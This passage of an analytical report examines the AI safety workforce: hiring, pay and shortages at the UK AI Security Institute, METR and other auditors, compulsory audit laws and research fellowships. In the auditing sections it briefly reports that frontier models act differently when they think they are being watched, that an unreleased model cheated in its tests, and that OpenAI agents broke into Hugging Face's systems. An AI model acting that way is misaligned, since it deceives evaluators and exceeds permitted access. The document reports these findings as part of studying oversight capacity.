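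Suppose, though, that the safety workforce is too small. Employers may have no money for more posts, they may have posts and find nobody good enough to fill them, or they may have both money and candidates and prefer to spend on something else. Only a lack of qualified candidates is a shortage in the economist's sense. Each explanation predicts different things about hiring:

| Evidence | Too little money for posts | Too few qualified applicants | Employer prefers other work |
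|---|---|---|---|
| Open safety posts | Few, and soon filled | Many, and open for months | Few, and soon filled |
| Good applicants turned away | Many | Almost none | Many |
| Pay for safety staff | Flat | Rises faster than in similar jobs | Moves with pay in similar jobs |
| Effect of a larger budget | More safety staff | Higher pay or unspent money | More staff elsewhere |

Job advertisements alone can't settle the matter because, as the research group Epoch AI cautions, a single listing may lead to one hire, ten or none. Employers would have to publish how long safety posts stay open, how many candidates pass the practical test, and how many of those they reject only because no posts are left. It would also help to know how many engineers at the companies ask to move to a safety team and how many of those requests the companies refuse.

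The limited evidence suggests that the explanation differs between employers. At the frontier companies, the companies' own choices probably matter most. They hire engineers by the thousand, and Mentat mentions reports that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce in 2026. A company that can hire on that scale could assign more engineers to guardrails and evaluations, which require much the same skills as product work. OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, lasted less than a year, and Fortune (2024) reported that the company never gave it the resources it had promised. Kolter said other teams had taken over some of its research. The episode also shows a limit of headcounts, since a fully staffed team can still lack the resources to do its work.

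A shortage of people who can do original alignment research doesn't explain why the companies have so few people in safety jobs that need ordinary engineering skills. For the most senior posts, the companies could argue that few people can do this research and that moving a product engineer to a safety team doesn't make them able to do it, and they may be right.

Non-profits have less freedom to choose, and they may lack either money or candidates. A general lack of money is less likely now that Coefficient Giving's technical grants have more than tripled, although the small number of grantmakers can delay funding. Plenty of people want to enter the field, since fellowships expect to train over 2,000 in 2026 alone, but it is uncertain how many of them can do the work without close supervision.

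*How much technical talent is there?* (2026) tested whether skilled people exist outside the field. The study identified 403 consultancies that offer machine learning services and estimated that they employ 1,121 highly technical researchers, with an 80 per cent interval from 252 to 3,165. Of 97 companies approached about a work trial, twenty applied, eight took part, and five earned at least a conditional recommendation for technical safety work. With only eight participants, the true pass rate could be anywhere from about 25 to 90 per cent. The result may also be biased upwards, because the companies volunteered and presumably put their best people on the trial. The central estimate of researchers is still almost twice McAleese's technical total, and a safety organisation could buy their time by contract without persuading anyone to change jobs. If many consultancies can do the work, part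 of the talent shortage that non-profits describe may result from where they look.

The answer could also change as employers hire more. For safety staff to make up 10 per cent of 11,000 employees, the four companies would need about 730 more, which exceeds the number of people on McAleese's technical list. The companies could fill many of the engineering posts from their own product teams. But they would have to recruit experienced researchers from the non-profits, universities and government institutes that employ most of the people on that list, so a company's decision to take safety more seriously could leave those employers with a shortage.

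## The UK AI Security Institute: hiring for government against company pay

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) could lose staff if frontier AI companies enlarged their safety teams. It tests the companies' models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and researches ways to keep AI systems under control. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. AISI publishes its salaries, so anyone can check how far they fall below company pay.

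The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its website lists over 100 technical staff, including senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. That is more than twice the 50 full-time-equivalent technical staff in McAleese's 2025 list. A March 2026 job advert for *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, which uses the institute's old name, the AI Safety Institute, gives a total of around 250 staff, while a June advert for *Director AISI* gives about 200. AISI may have shrunk, or the two adverts may have counted different people.

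DSIT has allotted AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the four years after that, so inflation will reduce what the money buys. The four later years add up to the £240 million announced in DSIT's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*. AISI also runs the Alignment Project, which has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 research teams around the world. These grants fund safety research by people AISI doesn't have to recruit.

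### What AISI pays

The most recent salaries come from a September 2026 advert for researchers on the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, which tries to defeat AI companies' safeguards. The pension column uses AISI's contribution rate of 28.97 per cent of base salary.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total pay | Pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | £11,500 |
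| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | £13,700 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | £17,900 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | £21,600 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | £21,600 |

The allowance makes up almost half of Level 7 pay. Without it, AISI's most senior researchers would earn about as much as its most junior ones do now.

These salaries are high for public-interest research in Britain. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, advertised a fixed-term research post in London in 2026 at £45,505 to £51,241. AISI's lowest salary is 27 per cent above the top of that range.

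But AISI has not raised total pay for at least 17 months. An advert on Jobijoba from about April 2025, *Societal Resilience Data Scientist / Research Scientist*, lists the same totals. Base salaries have since risen by 8 to 12 per cent, but AISI has cut the allowance by the same amount in pounds, so staff have gained only through their pensions, by about £1,700 a year at the top level. If pay for AI skills rose by 11 per cent a year, as Bain estimates, salaries elsewhere rose by about 16 per cent over the same period.

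In Arrow and Capron's model, AISI has a very low reaction rate, so any shortage there could last a long time.

### What companies advertise, and what they call safety

LinkedIn's chief executive, Daniel Shapero, told a recruitment conference that AI safety job postings had risen by 91 per cent in twelve months, according to InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026), an article on a Ukrainian technology news site. The category covers technical researchers and engineers who reduce risks, and analysts and safety policy specialists, some of whom check that a product complies with the law or the company's own rules.

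The advertised salaries in the same article illustrate how broad the term is. All are upper limits.

| Employer | Post | Highest advertised salary |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Data scientist on a safety team | $325,000 |
| Anthropic | Analyst enforcing safety rules, including child protection | $285,000 |
| Google | Strategist for child and family safety policy | $239,000, plus a bonus of up to 20 per cent and shares |
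| Meta | Programme manager for integrity and compliance | $209,000, plus bonus and shares |

At least three of these four jobs involve protecting users or enforcing rules, not research on controlling more capable models, so the 91 per cent rise doesn't measure how fast demand for alignment researchers is growing. Postings for some other AI jobs grew faster, including those for "forward-deployed" experts, who install AI in customers' businesses, which rose by 226 per cent.

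A 91 per cent rise in postings also does not mean that the workforce nearly doubled. If a hypothetical field of 1,000 people filled 200 new posts last year and 382 this year, it would have grown by 20 per cent in the first year and 32 per cent in the second, which is within the range of 16 to 40 per cent suggested by McAleese's data.

### A senior researcher's pay in both places

The next table compares annual pay at AISI's Level 7 with three possible company packages, at an assumed exchange rate of $1.35 to the pound. Only the AISI figure includes the employer's pension contribution.

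| Package | Yearly value | Multiple of AISI's package |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, Level 7 | £167,000 | 1.0 |
| OpenAI's top advertised salary for a safety data scientist | £241,000 | 1.4 |
| The same salary plus $300,000 a year in shares (an invented amount) | £463,000 | 2.8 |
| Top 1 per cent of publishing AI scientists in American industry | £1.4 million | 8.6 |

The $1.94 million in the last row is in 2015 dollars and comes from the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of American earnings records. That figure covers all AI research, so few safety researchers are likely to earn that much. The comparison also exaggerates the gap for someone who wants to stay in London, because the company salaries are probably American.

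Shares make the largest difference for most senior staff, and their value used to be hard to judge. Since Anthropic's flotation in November 2026, its shares have had a market price, which makes its offers easier to compare with a government salary. This could make recruitment harder for AISI, because employees who would forfeit shares by leaving have a clearer idea of what they would lose. It could also help AISI, because those who already own shares can sell them and live on less. In the table's third row, moving to AISI costs about $400,000 a year before tax, so someone with $2 million in saleable shares could cover the loss for five years.

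Press reports of a private negotiation put one Meta offer in 2025 at $250 million over four years, or $62.5 million a year, almost 280 times AISI's package. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also claimed that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, but Lucas Beyer, one of the researchers who moved from OpenAI to Meta, denied receiving one. Altman had an interest in portraying his competitor's recruits as mercenary. Meta wanted these people to build more capable models, so its offers are weak evidence of what a safety researcher can earn.

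AISI could probably afford to pay its most senior researchers more by spending less on computing or grants. Raising the salaries of the top 20 from £145,000 to £241,000 would cost an extra £1.9 million a year, about 3 per cent of its budget. The number 20 is hypothetical, and the calculation ignores payroll taxes. For comparison, employing a hundred technical staff on £110,000 each would cost about £12.8 million a year with pensions, or 21 per cent of the budget.

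The civil service's pay structure is a more likely obstacle. AISI offered its next Director £100,000 to £162,500, so a researcher on £241,000 would earn far more than the person running the institute. Even if AISI paid that much, it would match the company's salary but not its shares.

### What AISI offers instead of money

In its adverts, AISI emphasises benefits other than pay that are hard to find elsewhere. Its researchers can use several companies' models before release, with ample computing power. They can publish and pursue their own ideas without pressure to ship a product, and they have direct lines to the Prime Minister's office. According to the *Chief Research Officer* advert, the institute's most senior scientist makes the final decisions on technical priorities and advises ministers and the security services.

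Access to unreleased models is probably the most valuable of these for an evaluator, but AISI doesn't control it. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. In September 2026, according to press reports cited in the paper, the White House asked the companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. If this happens often, a researcher who accepted lower pay to study unreleased models has less reason to stay.

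AISI can also hire faster than most of government. In 2024 it told the Civil Service Commission, which ensures that British officials are hired through fair and open competition, that this process was too slow for recruiting AI specialists. Candidates in the field normally start work one week after applying, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission let AISI appoint a small number of people without open competition, as long as the posts were of an agreed type and candidates passed technical and behavioural interviews. It later allowed more such appointments and offered the arrangement to other public bodies.

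But appointments made this quickly are for a fixed term. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 senior appointments at AISI notified between April and October 2025, each for 24 months. They include the head of alignment, the chief information security officer and several research engineers.

A fixed term may help attract company staff, since two years in government is easier to accept than a permanent pay cut. Someone who gave up the package shown in the table, including shares, would lose about £593,000 over the two years and could then go back. But short terms require AISI to recruit constantly. If its 100 technical staff stayed for two years on average, it would need 50 new people a year, compared with 25 if they stayed for four. New staff also take up experienced colleagues' time. Not all of AISI's technical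 staff have 24-month terms, and some of those who do will probably stay on in another post.

Nationality is less of a barrier than in many government jobs. AISI may be able to hire researchers from any country, although it requires a basic background check and strongly prefers people who are eligible for a higher clearance. Its management posts are more restricted. Applicants for deputy director, a job that includes recruiting researchers from AI companies, had to hold an active security clearance already, and few people at those companies have one.

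### Does AISI have a shortage?

AISI built a technical staff of over 100 in less than three years, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri consider it effective at recruiting top technical talent into government despite the lower pay. The Civil Service Commission reached a similar view, though it was describing the success of its own scheme.

It is harder to establish how many more people AISI would hire if it could. In October 2026, its recruitment site had eight adverts. At least four were "expressions of interest", which invite applications without naming a particular vacancy. These suggest that AISI wants more specialists in areas such as cyber risks and the control of AI agents, but they aren't evidence of many empty posts.

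High standards could also leave posts unfilled. AISI advertised for a deputy director who was "comfortable not making a hire rather than making a mediocre one".

Cavanaugh and Camilleri see technical staff time as the main constraint on what AISI can take on. They would like it to help British testing companies grow and to research ways of verifying what AI developers do, but they warn against overstretching its technical staff, whom they call "its most critical asset". Helping those companies grow could also make it harder for AISI to recruit, because they would want many of the same evaluators. British firms that test AI systems or certify them as trustworthy now contribute over £1 billion a year to the economy, and the government thinks this could reach nearly £20 billion by 2030.

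AISI advertised for both of its co-leader posts in June 2026, and its Chief Technology Officer, Jade Leung, stepped back from her full-time roles at the end of September because of personal circumstances. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she continues to advise AISI and has taken a part-time post at Stanford. None of this suggests that higher pay is drawing AISI's leaders away. Judging whether AISI is losing staff to company pay would require data on how many researchers leave each year and where they go.

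### The European and American counterparts

The EU's AI Office has a legal advantage over AISI. It is part of the European Commission, which can demand access to general-purpose models under the AI Act and fine developers that refuse. The office's evaluators therefore don't depend on the companies' goodwill, but it needs lawyers and compliance specialists as well as researchers. McAleese put its safety staff at 50 FTEs, all non-technical. EU institutions normally hire only EU citizens, which excludes most people in London and San Francisco.

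Like AISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, was set up to test models by voluntary agreement. It is closer to the companies but competes with them more directly for staff, and federal agencies generally hire only American citizens. AISI can hire foreigners, which gives it an advantage over both.

### What universities lose

Universities have no special allowance that can double a researcher's salary. By 2019, 68 per cent of AI researchers in the United States worked in industry, up from 48 per cent in 2001, according to the Becker Friedman Institute. Pay for the top 1 per cent in universities rose only from $301,000 to $392,000 after inflation, and average academic salaries fell in real terms.

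Researchers who leave universities for industry publish 65 per cent fewer papers a year on average and file many more patents. This matters for safety because evaluators and governments outside the companies rely on published research. However, the figures cover all AI research, and a company's safety team may publish more than its product teams. Those who leave are mostly young, so universities also lose people who would have supervised students for decades.

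Universities used to lose less when companies hired their academics. Before ChatGPT, companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind let many established academics work part-time and keep a university position, so they could still teach and train doctoral students. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) quotes a New York University academic who thinks fierce competition for talent has made such arrangements rarer, but other professors have noticed no change.

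Besides salaries, the companies offer researchers more computing power and earlier access to new models. BCG, a consultancy, calculates that the largest academic computing project in American history, at $457 million over ten years, costs about what one large cloud company spends in a few weeks. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier and Bharat Chandar (2026) add that company researchers use models months ahead of the public ones. The median researcher at OpenAI gets the equivalent of 3.1 days' work from AI agents for each day of human labour. Frazier and Chandar, who work at the University of Texas and Stanford, have seen colleagues leave both universities and fear that society will lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build.

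If a researcher can do three times as much inside a company, higher academic salaries will not be enough to keep people who care mainly about their research. Access to computing power and advanced models would address this directly and make the researchers who stay more productive.

### Should safety researchers leave the companies?

This gap in resources is also the best argument for doing safety work inside a company. A researcher there can study a model during training, run experiments that no university could afford, and argue against a release before it happens. AISI receives some models before release, but usually after the developer has made the main design decisions.

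People at the AI Security Institute (AISI) argue that a government can do things a company can't. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining, wrote on its website that there is much important work only an organisation like AISI can do. He reasoned that risky actions are easier to avoid if there are many safe and beneficial alternatives, which AISI can help create. He cites its role in securing commitments from governments and companies at the international summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul.

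While recruiting for his AISI team in *Joseph Bloom's Shortform*, Bloom says he thinks government expertise matters most if politicians become willing to regulate AI firmly, because they would then need people who already know which rules work. He concedes that this may be the less likely outcome. On his view, then, much of the benefit of joining AISI depends on a political change that may never happen. The White House's intervention in September 2026 weakens the argument, because it showed that Britain's influence depends partly on American consent.

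Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, goes further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He accepts that company staff have far more information and resources than outsiders, but argues that safety work at the companies doesn't slow a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He wants people who put safety first to work elsewhere, for example at LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero, but he says it lacks time and people. Bengio is therefore recruiting too, although he was warning about these risks long before he was hiring for LawZero.

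The disagreement is largely about whether employees can change a company's decisions. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes trying to stop Google from signing an AI agreement with the Pentagon. He lobbied senior colleagues, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and drafted a framework for such deals, but nobody evaluated the framework and Google signed. The agreement concerned military use, not technical safety, so his experience leaves open whether a safety team could delay a dangerous model.

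New York Magazine interviewed eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A Chinese commentary on the interviews, *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), reports complaints that managers listened carefully, promised change and did nothing. Most of the eight knew about the risks when they joined but later lost trust in the companies' leaders. All of them had left, though, and employees who win an argument internally have less reason to give an interview about it. Some former employees may also stay silent because a company can make them choose between keeping shares they have earned and being free to criticise it.

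The answer also depends on which job the recruit leaves. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had worked on making models more capable and autonomous. If someone like him moves to AISI, the company's capabilities work loses a researcher and safety work gains one. If a member of Anthropic's safety team makes the same move, they only do safety work in a different place, and the net benefit depends on who replaces them. The company can fill the vacancy more easily than AISI could because it pays more. But it may well hire from AISI, a university or a non-profit, in which case the organisations outside the companies gain one researcher and lose another.

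## METR and the supply of independent AI auditors

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, advertises salaries up to two and a half times what AISI pays its most senior researchers, but it still can't find enough people. It studies what AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) can do and whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, founded METR in 2022. She told Business Insider in the summer of 2026 that METR would ideally be many times larger, and that a shortage of people rather than money limited its growth.

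金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, reports that METR has 35 staff and advertises salaries of up to $503,000. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said a lack of people already limits how many questions the team can study, especially about how models reason internally.

### Staff, pay and money

METR's finances support Barnes's claim that it has enough money. By August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. If each employee costs $500,000 a year including benefits and overheads (an invented figure), that would pay 35 people for four years. A charity also has little to gain from telling donors that it has enough money, although Barnes has an interest in attracting applicants.

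METR's staff has grown slowly. McAleese counted 31 full-time equivalents there in 2025. In late November 2026, METR's staff page listed 25 technical staff and seven operations staff, plus leaders and policy staff, so the total is probably somewhat above 35.

Meanwhile, METR has raised the pay it offers. The table gives the ranges from four of its adverts.

| Post | Year | Salary range |
|---|---|---|
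| Research scientist | 2024 | $158,000–$365,000 |
| Research engineer | 2024 | $180,000–$420,000 |
| Researcher, first advert | 2026 | $250,000–$450,000 |
| Researcher, second advert | 2026 | $285,548–$503,116 |

Even the lower of METR's two 2026 pay ranges starts 58 per cent above its 2024 range for research scientists and tops out 23 per cent above it. Pay for AI skills would also rise 23 per cent over two years at the 11 per cent a year that Bain estimates. METR has therefore raised pay as Arrow and Capron would expect of an employer with a real shortage, whereas AISI has kept its pay flat.

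It is harder to tell how many posts are unfilled. The advert with the highest salary, METR's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), appeared on 10 March and was still online on 12 June, but one advert can lead to several hires.

### Why high pay has not filled the posts

Few people can design a test of an AI system that experts will trust. METR asked AI models to design such tests as part of the work behind *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, although the same models keep improving at coding. METR can therefore hand more of its programming to AI, but it still needs people to decide what to measure.

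Auditing is also harder because frontier models adapt their behaviour to the person they think they are talking to, as Transluce, another non-profit evaluator, found. Its leader, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that older models sometimes revealed this in their written reasoning, but newer ones don't. He said the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem. An evaluator who only follows a checklist could miss this behaviour.

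METR also screens applicants carefully. According to METR's *Careers*, they may have to pass a coding test, take-home tasks, several interviews and a paid trial of about two days in the office. Many software companies ask for almost as much, and METR publishes no figures on how many applicants fail, so it is unclear how much its standards contribute to its unfilled posts. It has good reason to be strict because governments and companies rely on its results.

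METR's highest-paid post is based in Berkeley. METR helps with moving costs, but two-thirds of the NeurIPS authors in the Carnegie study work outside the United States, and many of the rest live far from California. Remote work would not suit everyone at METR, because some of its staff now work inside the companies.

The largest financial obstacle is company shares. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Business Insider that METR's pay is close to the companies' but doesn't include equity. Someone who earns $450,000 at a company plus $1 million a year in shares (both figures are invented) would lose almost two-thirds of their income by moving to METR at $503,000. They may also have to sell shares they already own, since Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

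METR could match such packages for a few people. In its other 2026 advert for researchers, METR offered to consider much higher pay for exceptional candidates. Paying ten people $1.45 million instead of $503,000 would cost an extra $9.5 million a year, which over four years would add up to more than half of the $71 million. Paying the whole staff that much would use up the money in about 17 months. Barnes's statement that money is not the limit is therefore true at METR's salaries, but would not be if METR had to match the companies' total compensation.

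New staff also need guidance from experienced colleagues, so METR could not absorb 35 newcomers at once even if it found them.

Painter thinks that more company employees would join the field if governments set up a clear system of regulation, and that it could then grow very quickly. This is plausible because auditors with legal backing would have more influence and job security than those who depend on a company's invitation, though Painter would benefit from such a system.

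### Does METR add people to safety work?

Joe Benton of Anthropic and Josh Engels of Google DeepMind left to join METR in September 2026, and METR's staff page listed both in November. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also promised in September to admit outside evaluators, but two hires are too few to confirm Painter's prediction.

Both were already safety researchers, so their moves added to the number of independent evaluators without enlarging the safety workforce.

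People in the field disagree about whether METR's hiring on balance adds to safety work or takes staff from other safety groups. METR's side says that only two or three of its employees had full-time jobs in technical safety research when they joined. It hired others straight from university, or from policy work and grantmaking. Critics say they recognise about half of the staff as people who had spent four to eight years around the field and would probably have joined another safety project if METR had not existed.

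Both sides may have their facts right, because one counts the jobs METR's staff left and the critics count the jobs they would otherwise have taken. If only three of METR's 25 technical staff came from safety jobs, METR added 22 people to the field by the first count. If 12 would otherwise have found safety work elsewhere, it added 13 by the second. Nobody can observe what those people would have done, but the critics' count better measures METR's effect on the field, because a newcomer who turns down another safety job is also a loss to that employer. The critics also consider experienced generalists scarcer than technical staff. If they are right, counting only technical jobs misses part of the loss to other employers.

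The estimate of two or three was made before Benton, Engels and Ryan Greenblatt arrived. METR listed Greenblatt among its technical staff in November. In June, his online profile listed him as chief scientist at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. OpenAI had asked both METR and Redwood to investigate the same incident that summer, so a move from one to the other doesn't increase the number of people available for such work.

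Both sides agree that Anthropic has drawn far more experienced people from the rest of the field than METR has. METR's small size also limits its effect. If half of its roughly 35 staff would otherwise have worked for other safety groups, those groups lost fewer than 20 people.

### The laws that would require auditors

Until recently, companies could decide whether to invite an evaluator. METR once resisted being called an auditor, explaining in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight.

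Several American legislators now want to make AI audits compulsory. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, calls the bodies that would carry them out "independent verification organisations". They would be separate from industry and government, much like the private firms that audit companies' accounts. The next table gives the position in mid-November 2026.

| Measure | What auditors would do | Status |
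|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | Check whether companies keep their own safety promises | Passed in July 2026 |
| Massachusetts, Mass Wins Act | Audit compliance every year and evaluate catastrophic risks about every four months | In conference in the state legislature |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Audit the largest companies' risk practices, and judge whether they are good enough | Introduced in the House, unlikely to pass this Congress |
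| Bill by Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (federal) | Audit companies under a system that starts in stages | In preparation, text not published |

The Massachusetts bill could still change or fail in conference, where a committee reconciles the versions passed by the two chambers. If the FRONTIER Act hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, will have to introduce it again.

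Earlier attempts to require audits failed. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one such bill in 2024, and New York legislators dropped an audit requirement from the RAISE Act before it became law. A forecast of demand for auditors should therefore not count every proposed bill.

The measures would also need different kinds of people. Much of the work under the Illinois law is comparing what a company promised with what it did, and an experienced compliance auditor could learn enough about AI to do a good part of it. The Massachusetts bill would also require people who can judge whether a new model could contribute to a catastrophe, and METR already struggles to hire them. Kevin Frazier, the Texas law professor, is less optimistic about compliance work. He told Irwin that very few people can answer either the technical questions or related questions about how companies govern themselves.

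Companies have created some of the demand for auditors voluntarily. Those that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026 pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In October, Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

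In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but points out that they get less than the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. If OpenAI keeps that promise, it will need more of METR's time.

### How many auditors would be needed?

If eight companies each had a six-person team, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, they would need 48 people, more than METR's whole staff. METR's 25 technical staff could form four such teams, but METR would have to give up nearly all its research.

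The answer depends heavily on what an audit involves. Some of METR's past projects were small. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks trying to defeat the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Two people, one of them from Redwood, later did similar work at OpenAI. The estimates below assume a 48-week working year.

| Arrangement | Full-time auditors |
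|---|---|
| Two people visit each of eight companies for three weeks, three times a year | 3 |
| Six people stay at each of three companies | 18 |
| Eight companies undergo regular evaluations and audits like those in the Massachusetts bill | 40 |
| Six people stay at each of eight companies | 48 |
| Two organisations each place six people at each of eight companies | 96 |
| Twenty people stay at each of eight companies | 160 |

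The workloads in the third row are invented. They assume that each company has two models that need a risk evaluation every four months, and that each evaluation takes four people eight weeks. Each company also has a yearly compliance audit that takes five people ten weeks. That adds up to 1,936 person-weeks a year, or 40 full-time jobs. If all 16 models were due for evaluation at the same time, the work would require 64 people, four for each model.

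The fifth row is based on a request from evaluators. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask each company to admit several organisations with different expertise. One evaluator's mistake or bias would then be less likely to go unnoticed, but having two organisations examine the same things would double the number of auditors needed.

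The last row reflects the view of Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. He told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work. If a company had 20 roles, a team of six would leave most unexamined. But one expert could cover several related roles or divide their time between companies, so 160 is probably too high.

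McAleese found only about 100 FTEs in AI evaluation worldwide, at three organisations. An arrangement that needs 40 or 48 people would use nearly half of them, and one that needs 96 would use almost all. His list probably omits many qualified people, and the machine learning consultancies that passed a safety work trial could supply more. Even so, three visits a year are feasible now, while permanent teams at eight companies would require evaluators to hire many more people.

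### Making a small supply go further

A staged start would give evaluators time to hire. Jacobs told Irwin that her bill would include a transition in which the government does some of the work until enough independent organisations exist. The transition would help if the government employs specialists whom non-profits can't hire, for instance in biological weapons or cyberattacks, but much less if agencies had to recruit evaluators from METR and Apollo Research. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation generally can't hire foreigners, so it would have to choose from an even smaller group.

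Common standards could let less experienced people do more of the auditing. In accounting, junior staff follow a set procedure and a senior partner signs the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that AI users, investors and insurers need a similar service, in which experts examine confidential information and publish conclusions that outsiders can trust. AVERI, a non-profit, is designing standards for such audits. Its director of US policy, Nat Purser, told Irwin that continuous auditing is very demanding but not impossible to staff.

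The standards have to define both how to test a model and what counts as safe enough. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares three proposals and criticises OpenAI's because it would have the government specify only audit methods, while the other two would have the government set safety outcomes. Required outcomes may also save auditors time, since they don't have to argue with each company about what it should achieve. Fixed test procedures, by contrast, can soon go out of date. METR's best-known test, which measures the length of the tasks AI can complete, is close to its upper limit, and METR said in an August 2026 advert that a replacement would come into use over the following 6 to 18 months.

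That advert is for someone to run evaluations. A strong engineer can run a test that a researcher has designed, so separating the two jobs is another way to save scarce skills. METR has long offered to support governments and other auditors who want to use its methods. If one designer's tests kept four engineers busy, a field of 48 auditors would need about ten designers.

Universities can train some of these people, and Frazier already teaches some of the relevant skills. But Irwin warns that training may take longer than many expect. A student who starts a two-year course in 2027 won't be available before 2029, and will still have no experience of a real audit.

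AI can read far more material than a small team can. When METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, some of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long. METR used AI to analyse them at a cost of about $400,000, according to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026). The same amount would pay one well-qualified researcher for a year, but one person could not have read all the transcripts in that time. However, METR's team was unsure whether the AI's answers were correct, and checking them still takes skilled people.

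### Dependence on the companies

When few people can do a job, an auditor's most likely next employer is often the company being audited. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, by the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), describes a fictional evaluator who, halfway through an evaluation, is offered a job by the company at four times his salary plus shares. According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independence, doesn't cover pending job offers or recent employment. It also can't prevent an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of being invited back.

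Money can create a similar dependence. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier companies, but it uses large amounts of free computing from them. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, also objects that many evaluators share donors and board members with one another and employ former AI company staff. These ties show a risk of bias, but he would need examples of altered findings to show that it has affected the results. METR has published unwelcome findings, including a June 2026 report that GPT-5.6 Sol, then unreleased, repeatedly cheated in its tests.

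Social ties between auditors and AI companies are harder to regulate than donations. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and because Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. Chiodo and the law professor Lilian Edwards fear that auditors who share an office with company staff will come to see them as colleagues and find it harder to criticise them. But Chiodo also says that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are of little use to someone who can't ask questions about them.

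Scarcity also gives evaluators some bargaining power. If METR stopped working with Anthropic in protest, the company would be embarrassed and would have trouble finding an equally respected replacement. But this protects METR more than its staff, who still have to think about their next job. The bargaining power also lasts only while companies want a respected evaluator's approval. A law that required companies to have an evaluator, and let a public body appoint it, would give stronger protection.

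Stricter employment rules would reduce the conflict of interest but also the supply of auditors. METR would lose little if auditors could not examine a company they had worked for in the past two years, because it could still send Benton to Google DeepMind and Engels to Anthropic. If the rule instead excluded everyone who had recently worked at any frontier company, neither could do any audits until September 2028. A ban on joining an audited company afterwards would reduce the supply less visibly, because some researchers would refuse to become auditors if it closed off the best-paid jobs in their field. Evaluators could offer higher pay to compensate, but this would use more of their hiring budget.

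## MATS and the research fellowships: many entrants, few supervisors

METR could not train dozens of newcomers at once, and other safety organisations face the same limit, though they have plenty of newcomers to choose from. The usual way into safety research is a fellowship, a paid programme with a few months of mentored research. The best documented fellowship is MATS, which began in late 2021 and has offices in Berkeley and London. Its first full-scale cohort had 31 fellows and 7 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2022*. By 2026, a cohort had about 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

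### From applicant to hire

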